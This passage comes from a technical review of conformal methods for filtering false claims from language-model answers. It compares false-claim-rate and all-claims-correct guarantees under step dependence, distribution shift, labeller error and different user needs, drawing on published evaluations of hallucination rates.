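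The method needs much more computation than deleting steps from one solution. The experiment used 500 MATH problems, split ten times into 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. It required 10,000 solutions from Llama 3.3 70B, scores for every step from GPT-4o, and labels from GPT-5.4. In the tested version, each new problem also needs 20 scored solutions.

In return, more of the solutions reached a correct final answer. At target success rates of 60% or higher, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left very many solutions incomplete. As the target rose, completeness fell more slowly with the sampling system, and it increased among the solutions that system returned. At low targets, the filter produced complete solutions more often because the sampling system abstained at least 10% of the time.

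The advantage was less clear on biographies. The judge model chose heavily edited biographies over refusals, and the biographies the sampling system returned were slightly more likely to contain an error than the filter's non-empty ones. Sampling can help only if the model sometimes writes a good answer. The experiments didn't include the graph filter, so they don't show whether sampling also produces more complete solutions than a filter that accounts for dependence between claims.

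### Counting every step that rests on a false one

The false-claim fraction can take dependence into account if its labels do. Let $Z_v = 1$ if step $v$ is correct given the steps it relies on, and 0 otherwise. Hittesdorf and colleagues count a step as coherently factual only if it and all its ancestors are correct, which corresponds to the label

$$\tilde Y_v = \prod_{u \,\in\, \{v\} \cup \mathrm{Anc}(v)} Z_u.$$

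If the filter always keeps a step's ancestors along with it, a natural loss is the share of kept steps with $\tilde Y_v = 0$. In the ten-step solution with an error in step 1, this share is 100% instead of 10%. The share is 60% if the only error is in step 5, and 10% if the only error is in step 10.

Annotators would still need to provide only one label per step. The loss is between 0 and 1, so learn then test and Aldirawi and colleagues' bound apply to it unchanged. For a chain of steps, calibration becomes easier than for the ordinary fraction. The filter then always keeps the first $m$ steps for some $m$. If the first error is in step $k$, the loss is

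$$\tilde F = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m < k,\\[2pt] 1 - \dfrac{k-1}{m} & \text{if } m \ge k. \end{cases}$$

A stricter threshold can only reduce $m$, so this loss is monotone and the original proof of conformal risk control applies.

In a solution with separate branches, the new loss can still rise, because the filter may delete a correct branch before a faulty one. Treating every solution as a chain would prevent this but would probably keep less text, as it did on MATH.

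The new loss is much stricter than the ordinary fraction. Suppose a ten-step solution has one error, equally likely to be in any step, and the filter keeps every step. The average loss is then 55%, so a 10% limit would allow errors in about 18% of such solutions, whereas the ordinary fraction would allow one in every solution. For long chains of reasoning, false-claim-rate control with these labels would therefore be fairly close to an all-claims-correct guarantee, and would probably save much less text than it does for medical answers.

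The loss also depends on the graph, since a missing arrow makes it too low and an unnecessary one makes it too high. Some steps have two independent justifications and need only one, but an ordinary graph can't distinguish them from steps that need both. If the graph includes both justifications, such a step would count as false when only one of them fails. Finally, an error in the last step of a ten-step solution still adds only 10%, even though that step contains the answer. A user who mainly needs the answer would have to give that step extra weight or calibrate on the answer's correctness alone.

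## Retrieval-based answers when test conditions differ from calibration

Most of the filters described so far met their targets in tests that split one dataset at random, which makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable. Mohri and Hashimoto warned that their guarantee may fail if the questions change drastically after calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues examined such failures in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model answers from retrieved text, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (2026). All-claims-correct filters missed their targets when the calibration answers came from a different model or when the test answers contained extra false claims.

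### Questions, references and scores

The study assumes perfect retrieval, so every question came with a reference text from which the answer could be found or deduced.

| Dataset | Questions in the main tests | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Biographies of 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH | 1,050 competition problems | Background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 real search queries | The dataset's own long answer |

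GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, also split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged the ones that were kept. The calibration method was Mohri and Hashimoto's.

The researchers compared prompting a language model to rate a claim against the reference with using a small entailment model, trained to judge whether one text supports another. On biographies, an entailment model given the whole reference did at least as well as the language models, but on mathematics the language models kept more true claims. Larger language models weren't reliably better scorers, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as the 32-billion version. Asking the language models for a number instead of a yes or no helped, as did averaging five ratings.

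Chen and colleagues say that the entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Their estimates imply a factor of about 29 for a single rating, which would rise to nearly 150 if five ratings were averaged.

### Measuring whether the answer is still useful

A filter can meet its target by deleting nearly everything, so the study adds four measures to the usual success rate:

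- The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the success rate among non-empty answers only.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among answers that had enough information before filtering.

If the question is where Lincoln was born, a filtered answer that says only that he was a US president is non-empty and contains no false claims, but it lacks sufficient correctness because it doesn't give his birthplace.

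At strict targets, filtering with any of the scores left few true claims and removed every claim from many answers, as in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. The reference always contained the information the model needed, so an empty answer was a failure rather than a sensible refusal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, showing the reference to the scoring model as well as the answering model reduced the loss, especially at strict targets.

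They also report that conditional sufficient correctness is consistently at least as high as sufficient correctness. They take this as a sign that filtering mostly preserves useful content, but it would be true of any filter that only deletes claims. If 60% of answers were sufficient before filtering and 30% still are afterwards, the conditional measure is 50%, which is higher than 30% even though the filter made half of the sufficient answers insufficient. It is more useful to compare the conditional measure with 100%, because the gap is the share of sufficient answers that filtering made insufficient.

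### Calibrating on another model's answers

In the first robustness test, small open models wrote the test answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter either on 50 answers from the same model or on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers. With the GPT-4 data, the success rate often fell below the target, especially at strict targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment scores seemed robust to the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but the filter kept few true claims with them, and this robustness disappeared with Llama and SmolLM2 models.

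The test changed the labelling method as well as the answering model. GPT-4 wrote the calibration answers without reference texts, and Mohri and Hashimoto labelled them by hand, counting subjective claims as correct. GPT-5 nano labelled the test answers against the reference, with instructions to mark ambiguous claims as false. A threshold calibrated on the more generous labels could miss its target under the stricter ones even if the answers were equally accurate. With 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, the true success rate also varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so small misses are weak evidence of a problem. The larger misses support the paper's advice to calibrate with the same answering model and scoring method as the deployed system.

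### Adding plausible false claims

The second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote each replacement to resemble a mistake it might make, then checked whether it could plausibly have produced the claim. If not, it wrote another. The references stayed the same, so the test simulates a model that misuses good passages and doesn't show what happens when a search returns bad ones.

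The success rate dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. In mathematics, where changing one number can make a step false, it fell rapidly even when 10% of claims were false. Long answers make this worse because the same share means more false claims, and the filter must remove all of them.

Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers too, while keeping the share in the test answers at 25%. With 10% in calibration, the filter still missed its target. With 25%, it met the target but left far more answers empty, especially in mathematics. Calibration can restore the guarantee when the share of false claims is roughly known in advance, but it doesn't improve how well the scores distinguish false claims from true ones.

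### Why the two guarantees fail differently

An all-claims-correct threshold depends only on how high the false claims score, so it fails if more answers contain a false claim above the threshold than during calibration. A false-claim-rate threshold also depends on how many true claims score above it, so it can fail when fewer true claims pass, even if the model makes no more mistakes than before.

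The following numbers are an invented illustration. Each filter exactly meets a 10% target under its calibration conditions, and its threshold then stays fixed.

| Filter and conditions | True claims kept per answer | False claims kept | Answers with a false claim | Average false-claim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims correct: calibration | 9 | One in 10% of answers | 10% | 1% |
| All claims correct: more confident errors | 9 | One in 30% of answers | 30% | 3% |
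| All claims correct: fewer true claims | 3 | One in 10% of answers | 10% | 2.5% |
| False-claim rate: calibration | 9 | One in every answer | 100% | 10% |
| False-claim rate: more confident errors | 9 | Two in every answer | 100% | 18% |
| False-claim rate: fewer true claims | 3 | One in every answer | 100% | 25% |

The last row could describe a new model version that writes more concisely, or questions about subjects the references barely cover. Chen and colleagues didn't test false-claim-rate control, but their replacements would affect it in both ways, because each one adds a false claim and removes a true one.

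For either loss, the damage has a limit. Both losses lie between 0 and 1, so if $P$ is the distribution of labelled, scored answers in calibration and $Q$ the distribution in use, a fixed threshold satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \mathbb{E}_P[L] + d_{TV}(P,Q),$$

where the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. A distance of 0.2 could turn a 10% error rate into 30%. In practice the distance is hard to estimate, and computing it would require labels from the new conditions.

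### Reweighting for a different mix of questions

A shift is easier to correct for when the new questions come from the same groups as the old ones but in different proportions. Suppose a threshold succeeds on 95% of answers about well-known people and 85% of answers about obscure people. With equal numbers of each, it succeeds 90% of the time. If 80% of the answers are about obscure people, it succeeds only 87% of the time.

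Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat\lambda_k$ that a new question belongs to group $k$, and weight the calibration data accordingly. Applied to the all-claims-correct filter, their rule would choose

$$\hat\tau = \min\left\{\tau : \sum_k \hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(\tau)}{n_k+1} \ge 1-\alpha\right\},$$

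where $n_k$ is the number of calibration answers in group $k$ and $m_k(\tau)$ is how many of them have τ as a safe threshold. A question that is clearly about an obscure person then gets a threshold based almost entirely on other obscure people.

The proof assumes that answers within each group stay exchangeable with that group's calibration answers. It also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, or at least that, among questions given the same probabilities, they are right on average for every possible mix of groups. This is demanding because the right probability for an ambiguous question depends on the mix. A version that averages the classifier's output over a batch of new questions needs only that average to be right for each mix. Both assumptions are most realistic when each question's group is clear from the question.

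The main experiment used images from 26 groups of categories, and the images reveal their group fairly clearly. The researchers tested 100 different mixes with a 90% target. Without weighting, the success rate averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across mixes. Weighting separately for each image reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points, and weighting by the batch average reduced it to 0.6. The success rate averaged about 91% with either method. When the researchers had no group labels, they gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new one. This method also made results steadier in a test that flagged wrong short answers to trivia and mathematics questions, but the method has no comparable proof. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also weights calibration examples by how close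 they are to the new prompt.

In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied reweighting to claim filters. Their method estimates how much more common each kind of question and answer has become since calibration and updates the estimate as new questions arrive, without labels for them. They tested it on Cherian and colleagues' medical answers, with a shift towards longer answers, and on biographies, with a shift towards people whose Wikipedia pages get few views. The table gives the results for a gradual shift and a 90% target.

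| Filter | Medical: success rate | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: success rate | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 81% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Guarantees for groups | 94% | 39% | 72% | 91% |
| CoFact | 90% | 72% | 90% | 75% |

CoFact was close to its target in both cases. The simulated shifts were a favourable test for it because they had the mathematical form it assumes when estimating them. Its guarantee also concerns the average error rate over a long series of questions, and the bound on the deviation shrinks as the series and the calibration set grow. In a more demanding test on 1,450 prompts from real users, Hu and colleagues calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of its target at first but was near it after about 150 steps, while the basic filter stayed below target.

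The amounts of text kept are surprisingly high, since the basic filter kept almost nothing at the same target in Noh and colleagues' tests on these two collections. The gap suggests that the studies used different scores or defined success differently. *CoFact* defines success as having no false claims, but Hu and colleagues reused Cherian and colleagues' code and may have carried over its allowance of up to three false claims per biography. The comparison between filters is therefore more informative than the retention figures.

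The group filter's 72% on biographies is also odd. Under either guarantee, a filter that meets its target in every group should meet it for any mix of those groups, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the group error rates and can't exceed the largest of them. This can fail if the questions within a group change between calibration and testing, but the result is so far below the basic filter's that the group filter's setup may be partly responsible.

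Reweighting works only if some calibration answers resemble the new ones. If none do, as may happen after a switch to a different model, recalibration requires new labels.

### What 86% agreement leaves open

Even when test conditions match calibration, a guarantee applies to the labeller's verdicts, which may be wrong. For two of its three image tasks, *IntroConformal* calibrated its limit on the share of false claims using labels from GPT-5.4. One person checked 372 of those labels and agreed with 86%. The 14% disagreement is larger than the 10% risk target the paper used for each threshold, so even perfect control of the error rate under GPT-5.4's labels is weak evidence that the rate under a person's labels would be below 10%.

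The share of false claims among the about 202 that GPT-5.4 marked as true depends on the direction of the 52 disagreements. If the person rejected 52 of those claims, the share would be 26%. If the person instead accepted 52 claims that GPT-5.4 rejected, it would be zero. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.71. If that figure is correctly rounded, the person rejected at most 13 of the 202. This is reassuring, but it depends on the second decimal place of one statistic, and the check didn't focus on the high-scoring claims that a filter keeps.

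Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 biographical claims. GPT-5 nano's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the two students' labels matched each other on 73.0%. The researchers conclude that the model judges claims about as well as a person does. If the three labellers made independent mistakes, equally often on true and false claims, these figures would mean that each student mislabelled about 16% of claims and the model about 11%. If the labellers also shared some mistakes, the true error rates would be higher.

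### Random mistakes and missed false claims

Random labelling mistakes usually make a filter too strict. Suppose 5% of the kept claims are false and someone flips 5% of all labels at random. The flips mark a few false claims as true but many more true claims as false, so the apparent error rate rises to 9.5% and calibration sets a higher threshold. In *IntroConformal*, flipping 15% of the calibration labels instead of 5% lowered the measured false-claim fraction to below 0.1% and left 77% of the answers empty.

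*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in image classification. Calibrating on one annotator's labels, about 5% of which differed from the majority view, raised the success rate from 90% to about 93%. The paper argues that correcting for label noise is usually unnecessary. But in a simulation where rare categories were mislabelled as the most common one, the success rate fell below the target. A labeller who overlooks false claims makes this kind of mistake when most claims are true. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that such a bias could make the threshold lenient.

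The effect on each guarantee is simple to derive. Suppose the labeller accepts all true claims but misses each false one with probability μ, independently of its score and of the other labels. Let $\tilde V$ be the number of kept claims that the labeller would mark as false, out of $V$ that really are. The labeller sees no error in an answer only by missing all $V$ false claims, which has probability $\mu^V$. Therefore

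$$\mathbb{P}(\tilde V \ge 1) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\mu^V\right] \ge (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{P}(V \ge 1).$$

For the false-claim fraction, the labeller sees on average a share $1-\mu$ of the false claims, and the number of kept claims is unchanged, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde F] = (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[F].$$

Calibration limits the left-hand side of each equation to α, so both true error rates can be as high as $\alpha/(1-\mu)$. With false-claim-rate control, the true rate reaches this figure whenever the left-hand side equals α. With an all-claims-correct filter, it does so only if each faulty answer keeps a single false claim, because the labeller is likely to notice at least one of several. The table assumes that the apparent error rate is exactly 10%.

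| False claims missed by the labeller | True false-claim fraction | True share of answers with an error, one false claim each | True share of answers with an error, three false claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Missed false claims thus harm false-claim-rate control at least as much as they harm all-claims-correct filters. Wrongly rejected true claims, as in the medical answers, mainly make all-claims-correct filters delete too much. The all-claims-correct filter's advantage depends on the labeller's mistakes being independent. If the labeller misses either every false claim in an answer or none of them, as might happen when a reference text is wrong, both error rates rise to $\alpha/(1-\mu)$, regardless of how many false claims each answer has.

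The relevant μ is the miss rate among false claims that score above the threshold. These are the most plausible false claims, so a labeller that resembles the scoring model will probably miss a larger share of them than of false claims overall. If it missed 80%, an apparent error rate of 10% could correspond to an actual rate of 50%.

A user who knew the miss rate μ could compensate by calibrating at $\alpha(1-\mu)$, which is 8.6% for a 10% target and a 14% miss rate. Einbinder and colleagues describe a more general correction that changes α by about the total variation distance between true and noisy labels. Their formula adds this distance to α, apparently by mistake, since a stricter filter needs a smaller α. Subtracting the distance instead would reduce a 10% target to zero once the distance reached about 10 percentage points.

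Estimating μ requires better labels for some of the claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a model's labels with people's on a separate sample to measure the model's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of correct and incorrect items that it labels correctly. Here the specificity is 1 − μ. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this comparison measures agreement with people, who also make mistakes. Its correction requires known human error rates and, for any given item, independence between the human's and the model's mistakes. Both may well label a convincing false claim correct, and the estimate of μ would then be too low.

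## Which guarantee an overseer needs

Even with perfect labels and stable conditions, a filter can meet its target and still be unsuitable for its user. An overseer, a person or system that must decide whether to rely on a model's output, needs a limit on the kind of error that does harm in the intended use. Prinster and colleagues define the general problem as maximising expected reward while keeping expected loss at or below α. For claim filters, the reward is usually the amount of true text kept, so the overseer mainly has to choose the loss.

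### How errors turn into harm

One wrong number can make a dosing plan dangerous, even if every other claim in it is right. The patient follows the plan as a whole or not at all, so the relevant quantity is the probability that it contains any error. A legal filing is similar, because a judge who finds one invented case has reason to distrust the rest. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One sanctions order exceeded $110,000, but the attorneys in that case had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, so the amount doesn't show what a single error would have cost.

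A researcher with a list of search leads follows each one separately. A false lead wastes an hour and leaves the others as useful as before, so the harm grows with the number of false claims. With a false-claim fraction of 5%, a researcher who only has time for ten leads and picks them at random wastes half an hour on average, however long the list is. Picking the most surprising leads would probably waste more, because surprising claims are more likely to be false.

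Someone who follows every lead on the list needs a limit on the number of false claims, which neither guarantee provides. If each false lead takes an hour to follow, a 5% false-claim rate wastes an average of half an hour on a list of ten and five hours on a list of 100. The number of false claims is a monotone loss, so conformal risk control can limit its expected value directly if the list has a maximum length. With at most 50 claims per answer and 2,354 labelled answers, the safety margin is only 50/2,355, or about 0.02 claims.

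The two kinds of use also call for different thresholds. Suppose each true claim is worth $b$, each false one costs $w$, and the claims are used separately. A claim with probability $p$ of being true is then worth keeping if $pb > (1-p)w$, or

$$p > \frac{w}{w+b}.$$

The length of the answer doesn't matter. Now suppose that a single false claim makes the whole answer worthless, and that errors are independent. If an answer has $m$ claims and is entirely true with probability $s$, its expected value is $smb$. Adding another claim changes this to $sp(m+1)b$, which is an improvement only if

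$$p > \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

If one false claim makes a whole answer worthless, a twentieth claim is worth adding only if it is more than 95% likely to be true, and a fiftieth only if it is more than 98% likely. If an answer with a false claim also does as much harm as 80 true claims do good, the twentieth claim must be more than 99% likely to be true. A filter with one fixed threshold can't raise the required probability as the answer gets longer, although Noh and colleagues' method of multiplying the scores within an answer comes close.

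One error may spoil more than the answer that contains it. Suppose a program combines ten answers into one report, and an all-claims-correct guarantee limits the chance of an error in each answer to 10%. Up to 65% of reports could then contain an error if the answers are independent, and all of them could in the worst case. Calibrating each answer at 1% would limit the share of reports with an error to 10%. An error can also spoil only part of an answer, as when a false step undermines only the steps that depend on it.

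### What a spot check can find

Take 100 filtered answers with 20 claims each. A 5% false-claim fraction allows 100 false claims among the 2,000. There could be one in every answer, or all 100 could be in five answers that are false throughout. If an overseer checks $k$ of the 20 claims at random, the chance of finding at least one of $V$ false claims is

$$1 - \binom{20-V}{k}\bigg/\binom{20}{k}.$$

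| False claims among 20 | Chance that 5 checks find one | Chance that 10 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, 5% of all the claims are false, and the overseer checks five claims in each answer, discarding the answer if any of the five is false. If every answer contains one error, the overseer discards about 25 answers and the other 75 still have one error each, so the false-claim fraction remains 5%. Finding a lone error with 95% probability requires checking 19 of the 20 claims, so the filter saves the overseer almost no work. If the errors are instead concentrated in five answers that are entirely false, checking one claim per answer is enough to remove them all. Spot checks therefore work well alongside false-claim-rate control when errors cluster, but hardly help when errors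 are spread thinly.

An all-claims-correct guarantee limits how many answers contain any error, so errors can't be spread thinly across most answers. Spot-checking claims adds little further assurance. If each answer makes 20 claims, and 10% of answers contain a single error while the rest contain none, checking five claims in an answer and finding no errors lowers the chance that the answer is faulty from 10% to 7.7%.

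Auditing the filter takes much less checking under false-claim-rate control. A claim drawn at random from a random non-empty answer is false with a probability equal to the average false-claim fraction among those answers. By checking one claim in each of 100 answers, an overseer can therefore estimate a 5% rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. To estimate a 5% rate of answers containing any false claim with the same precision, the overseer also needs 100 answers but must check nearly all of their 2,000 claims.

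### Errors among the answers that readers see

If a filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers and leaves an error in 10 of the other 40, it meets an all-claims-correct guarantee that allows errors in 10% of answers. But a reader who sees only the 40 non-empty answers finds errors in 25% of them. This matters most at strict targets, which empty the most answers. At a 95% target, only 17% of GPT-6 Luna's answers kept any claims. The guarantee would have allowed errors in up to 29% of those, although the actual rate may have been much lower.

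Models that decline to answer raise the same problem. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of a set of short factual questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares how often five models invent software package names. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned (5.02%) and the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 32% of the prompts. Excluding refusals would raise the per-response rate to about 3.1%.

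To target the error rate among non-empty answers, an overseer can apply Angelopoulos's loss for selective classification to whole answers:

$$\mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{R \ge 1\} + \alpha.$$

This loss isn't monotone, because a stricter threshold can remove every claim from a correct answer while leaving a faulty one. Learn Then Test can still certify a threshold for it.

However, there may be no threshold that meets this kind of limit while still returning answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tuned thresholds to limit the error rate among the short questions that a model answered. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, scores based on the model's own uncertainty couldn't bring that rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every question. Some wrong answers looked as certain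 as right ones, so a stricter threshold removed both. When the target was strict, the measured error rate stayed well above it.

Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal representations brought the results much closer to the target. The scoring may explain part of the original shortfall, because Phillips and colleagues recorded the model's unfiltered error rate whenever a threshold rejected every question. The four models they tested were all small (3 to 8 billion parameters).

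Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, sets a separate limit on the error rate for each question. The system samples answers to a question and judges each one. If it gathers enough evidence that the model rarely gets that question wrong, it returns the next answer it samples. Otherwise it returns nothing. This is more informative than an average over questions, but for a 10% limit with 95% confidence, the bound requires roughly 300 sampled answers without an error. If the judge is reliable enough for this, the system could instead return an answer the judge has already approved.

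### Weighting claims by severity

Neither guarantee distinguishes a wrong dose from a wrong year of approval. To do so, an overseer can give each claim a weight $w_j$ for the harm it would do if false, and add up the weights of the false claims that the filter keeps:

$$W(\tau) = \sum_j w_j\,(1-Y_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{p_j \ge \tau\}.$$

Suppose each answer has two dose claims with a weight of 50 and 18 background claims with a weight of 1. Two filters each process 100 answers and keep all 20 claims in every answer, including one false claim in each of 20 answers. Under the first filter, all 20 false claims are background claims. Under the second, ten are dose claims and ten are background claims. Both filters leave errors in 20% of answers and have an average false-claim fraction of 1%, but the average of $W$ is 0.2 for the first and 5.1 for the second.

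Li and colleagues' filter for image descriptions limits the probability that a total like $W$ exceeds a tolerated amount. Mohandas defines a similar quantity but limits only how often an output breaks at least one rule. If harms add up, limiting the expected value of $W$ makes more sense. Because $W$ is monotone, conformal risk control can do this with a margin equal to the largest possible total divided by $n+1$. In the example, the largest total is 118, so the margin is 0.05 with 2,354 labelled answers but 1.2 with 100. Large weights therefore need more calibration data, since a few rare errors account for most of the expected harm.

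A weighted loss with one threshold for every claim also deletes too much, because if false doses often get high scores, the threshold has to rise for background claims too. With a benefit of 1 for each true claim, the rule for separate claims would keep a dose only if its probability of being true exceeded 98%, but would keep a background claim if that probability exceeded 50%.

The overseer could instead calibrate two thresholds on the same labelled answers, one to give the doses an all-claims-correct guarantee at 1% and the other to control the false-claim rate for the background at 10%. Both guarantees would hold for the same answer. The system would need to identify dose claims without using their labels, and a dose misclassified as background would get only the weaker guarantee.

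### What happens as models make fewer mistakes

If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, a filter that limits the fraction of false claims to 5% doesn't need to remove any claims. But if errors are independent, a 20-claim answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a 50-claim answer has a 39% chance.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both the share of all claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model with web access looks for the factual errors. The table combines OpenAI's figures, as Aigazine reports them, with those from an earlier OpenAI evaluation, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

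| Evaluation | Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| Earlier | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| Earlier | gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| Earlier | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Later | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Later | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Later | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking had very different results in the two evaluations, so the figures are comparable only within each evaluation. In the later one, GPT-5.2 Thinking would meet a 5% limit on the pooled share of false claims without any filter, but it would exceed a 5% limit on the share of responses with an error, even if minor errors didn't count. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* attributes the gap between the two rates to the many claims in most responses.

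Severity also explains some of the pattern. In the earlier evaluation, gpt-5-thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. Fewer than five in 100 responses contained a major error, so most of the incorrect claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

A model can also improve much more on one measure than on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because they contained more claims. The 23% probably refers to a drop in the rate of incorrect claims. If errors were rare and independent, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the gap between the two figures.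 The improvement was clear for someone using the claims separately but slight for someone who needed an entire answer to be right.

The same problem affects counts of errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, that model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also describes the model's answers as tighter, so some of the drop may come from making fewer claims, and the count doesn't measure how many answers still contained an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error that a user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The test conversations were selected as hard cases, so their error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

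Error rates also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing hallucinated less than 1% of the time in each of five fields, including law and finance. The same model with web search hallucinated in 38% of cases on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, about 30%. On the research questions, search cut the rate at which Opus cited nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of cases still contained details that the cited source didn't support.

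Newer models would probably do better on HalluHard, and the two tests measure errors differently. But one model's results on the two tests differ far more than successive models' results on ordinary conversations. A filter that limits the false-claim fraction to 5% may remove few or no claims from answers to everyday questions but a large share from answers to difficult legal ones.

For easy questions, an overseer who needs the whole answer to be right can ask for an all-claims-correct guarantee with an error rate of 1% instead of 10%. With 1,000 labelled answers, the threshold would be the tenth-highest of their calibration values, and the true error rate would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. That is reasonably precise, but at 20 claims per answer it requires 20,000 labels, and at such a low error rate the labeller's mistakes could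 easily outnumber the model's.

### Limiting the chance of a mostly wrong answer

Someone who reads an answer for a general picture of a subject may not mind a stray error, but would be badly misled if a large part of the answer were false. For this use, an overseer can choose a tolerated fraction γ and require

$$\mathbb{P}(F > \gamma) \le \alpha.$$

Statisticians call this false discovery exceedance control, and Mohri and Hashimoto's relaxed guarantee is one version of it. With 20 claims per answer and γ = 10%, an answer fails if it has three or more false claims. The table adds this measure to the earlier comparison of three ways errors could be distributed when the average false-claim fraction is 5%.

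| How the errors fall | Answers with any false claim | Answers with more than 10% false claims |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in 20 is false throughout | 5% | 5% |
| Each claim is false with probability 5%, independently | 64% | 7.5% |
| Every answer contains one false claim | 100% | 0% |

False-claim-rate control at 5% guarantees only that at most half of all answers have more than 10% false claims. An overseer who cares about badly wrong answers should therefore limit their frequency directly, for example by requiring that at most 5% of answers have more than 10% false claims. However, this limit allows a higher average false-claim fraction. If every claim is false in 5% of answers and 10% of claims are false in each of the others, the limit is met but the average is 14.5%.

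Mohri and Hashimoto's relaxed version also required every stricter threshold to be safe, which learn then test doesn't. Since each answer either passes or fails, the test can use exact binomial probabilities. With 400 labelled answers and both α and δ at 10%, the test accepts a single threshold if up to 31 answers (7.8%) fail, whereas Hoeffding's bound allows an average false-claim fraction of up to 4.6%.

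### A probability for each claim

A system could also keep the whole answer and show the reader how likely each claim is to be true. Liu and Wu tested this alongside the all-claims-correct filter on the same biographies. They used labelled claims about 80% of the people to convert raw confidence scores into calibrated probabilities, then tested those probabilities on claims about the other 20%.

The raw scores were very poor estimates of the probability that a claim was true. For Llama 2, the score based on repeated sampling differed from the actual share of true claims by about 57 percentage points (root mean square). Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the scores, reduced this gap to about 1.5 points, but the gap in the worst subgroup was still about 24 points. The probabilities were least reliable for people about whom Wikidata holds little information. Adding group membership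 to the regression cut the largest subgroup gap to about 8 points.

Group information helped the all-claims-correct filter less. With a 90% target for Llama 2, one method that used group information reduced the average miss from the target from 3.3 to 1.8 percentage points in the five groups that gained most, but raised it from 2.3 to 2.9 points in the five that did worst. Liu and Wu suggest that this may be partly due to the smaller calibration set. Each biography provides many labelled claims for calibrating probabilities, but only one value for calibrating the filter.

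If each claim in a text has a calibrated probability of being correct, overseers with different needs can use the same text. A doctor could ignore any claim about a dose with a probability below 98%, while a researcher could follow leads at 50%, without recalibration. Even if errors are dependent, the expected number of false claims above a fixed cutoff is the sum of $1-p_j$ over those claims, where $p_j$ is the probability for claim $j$.

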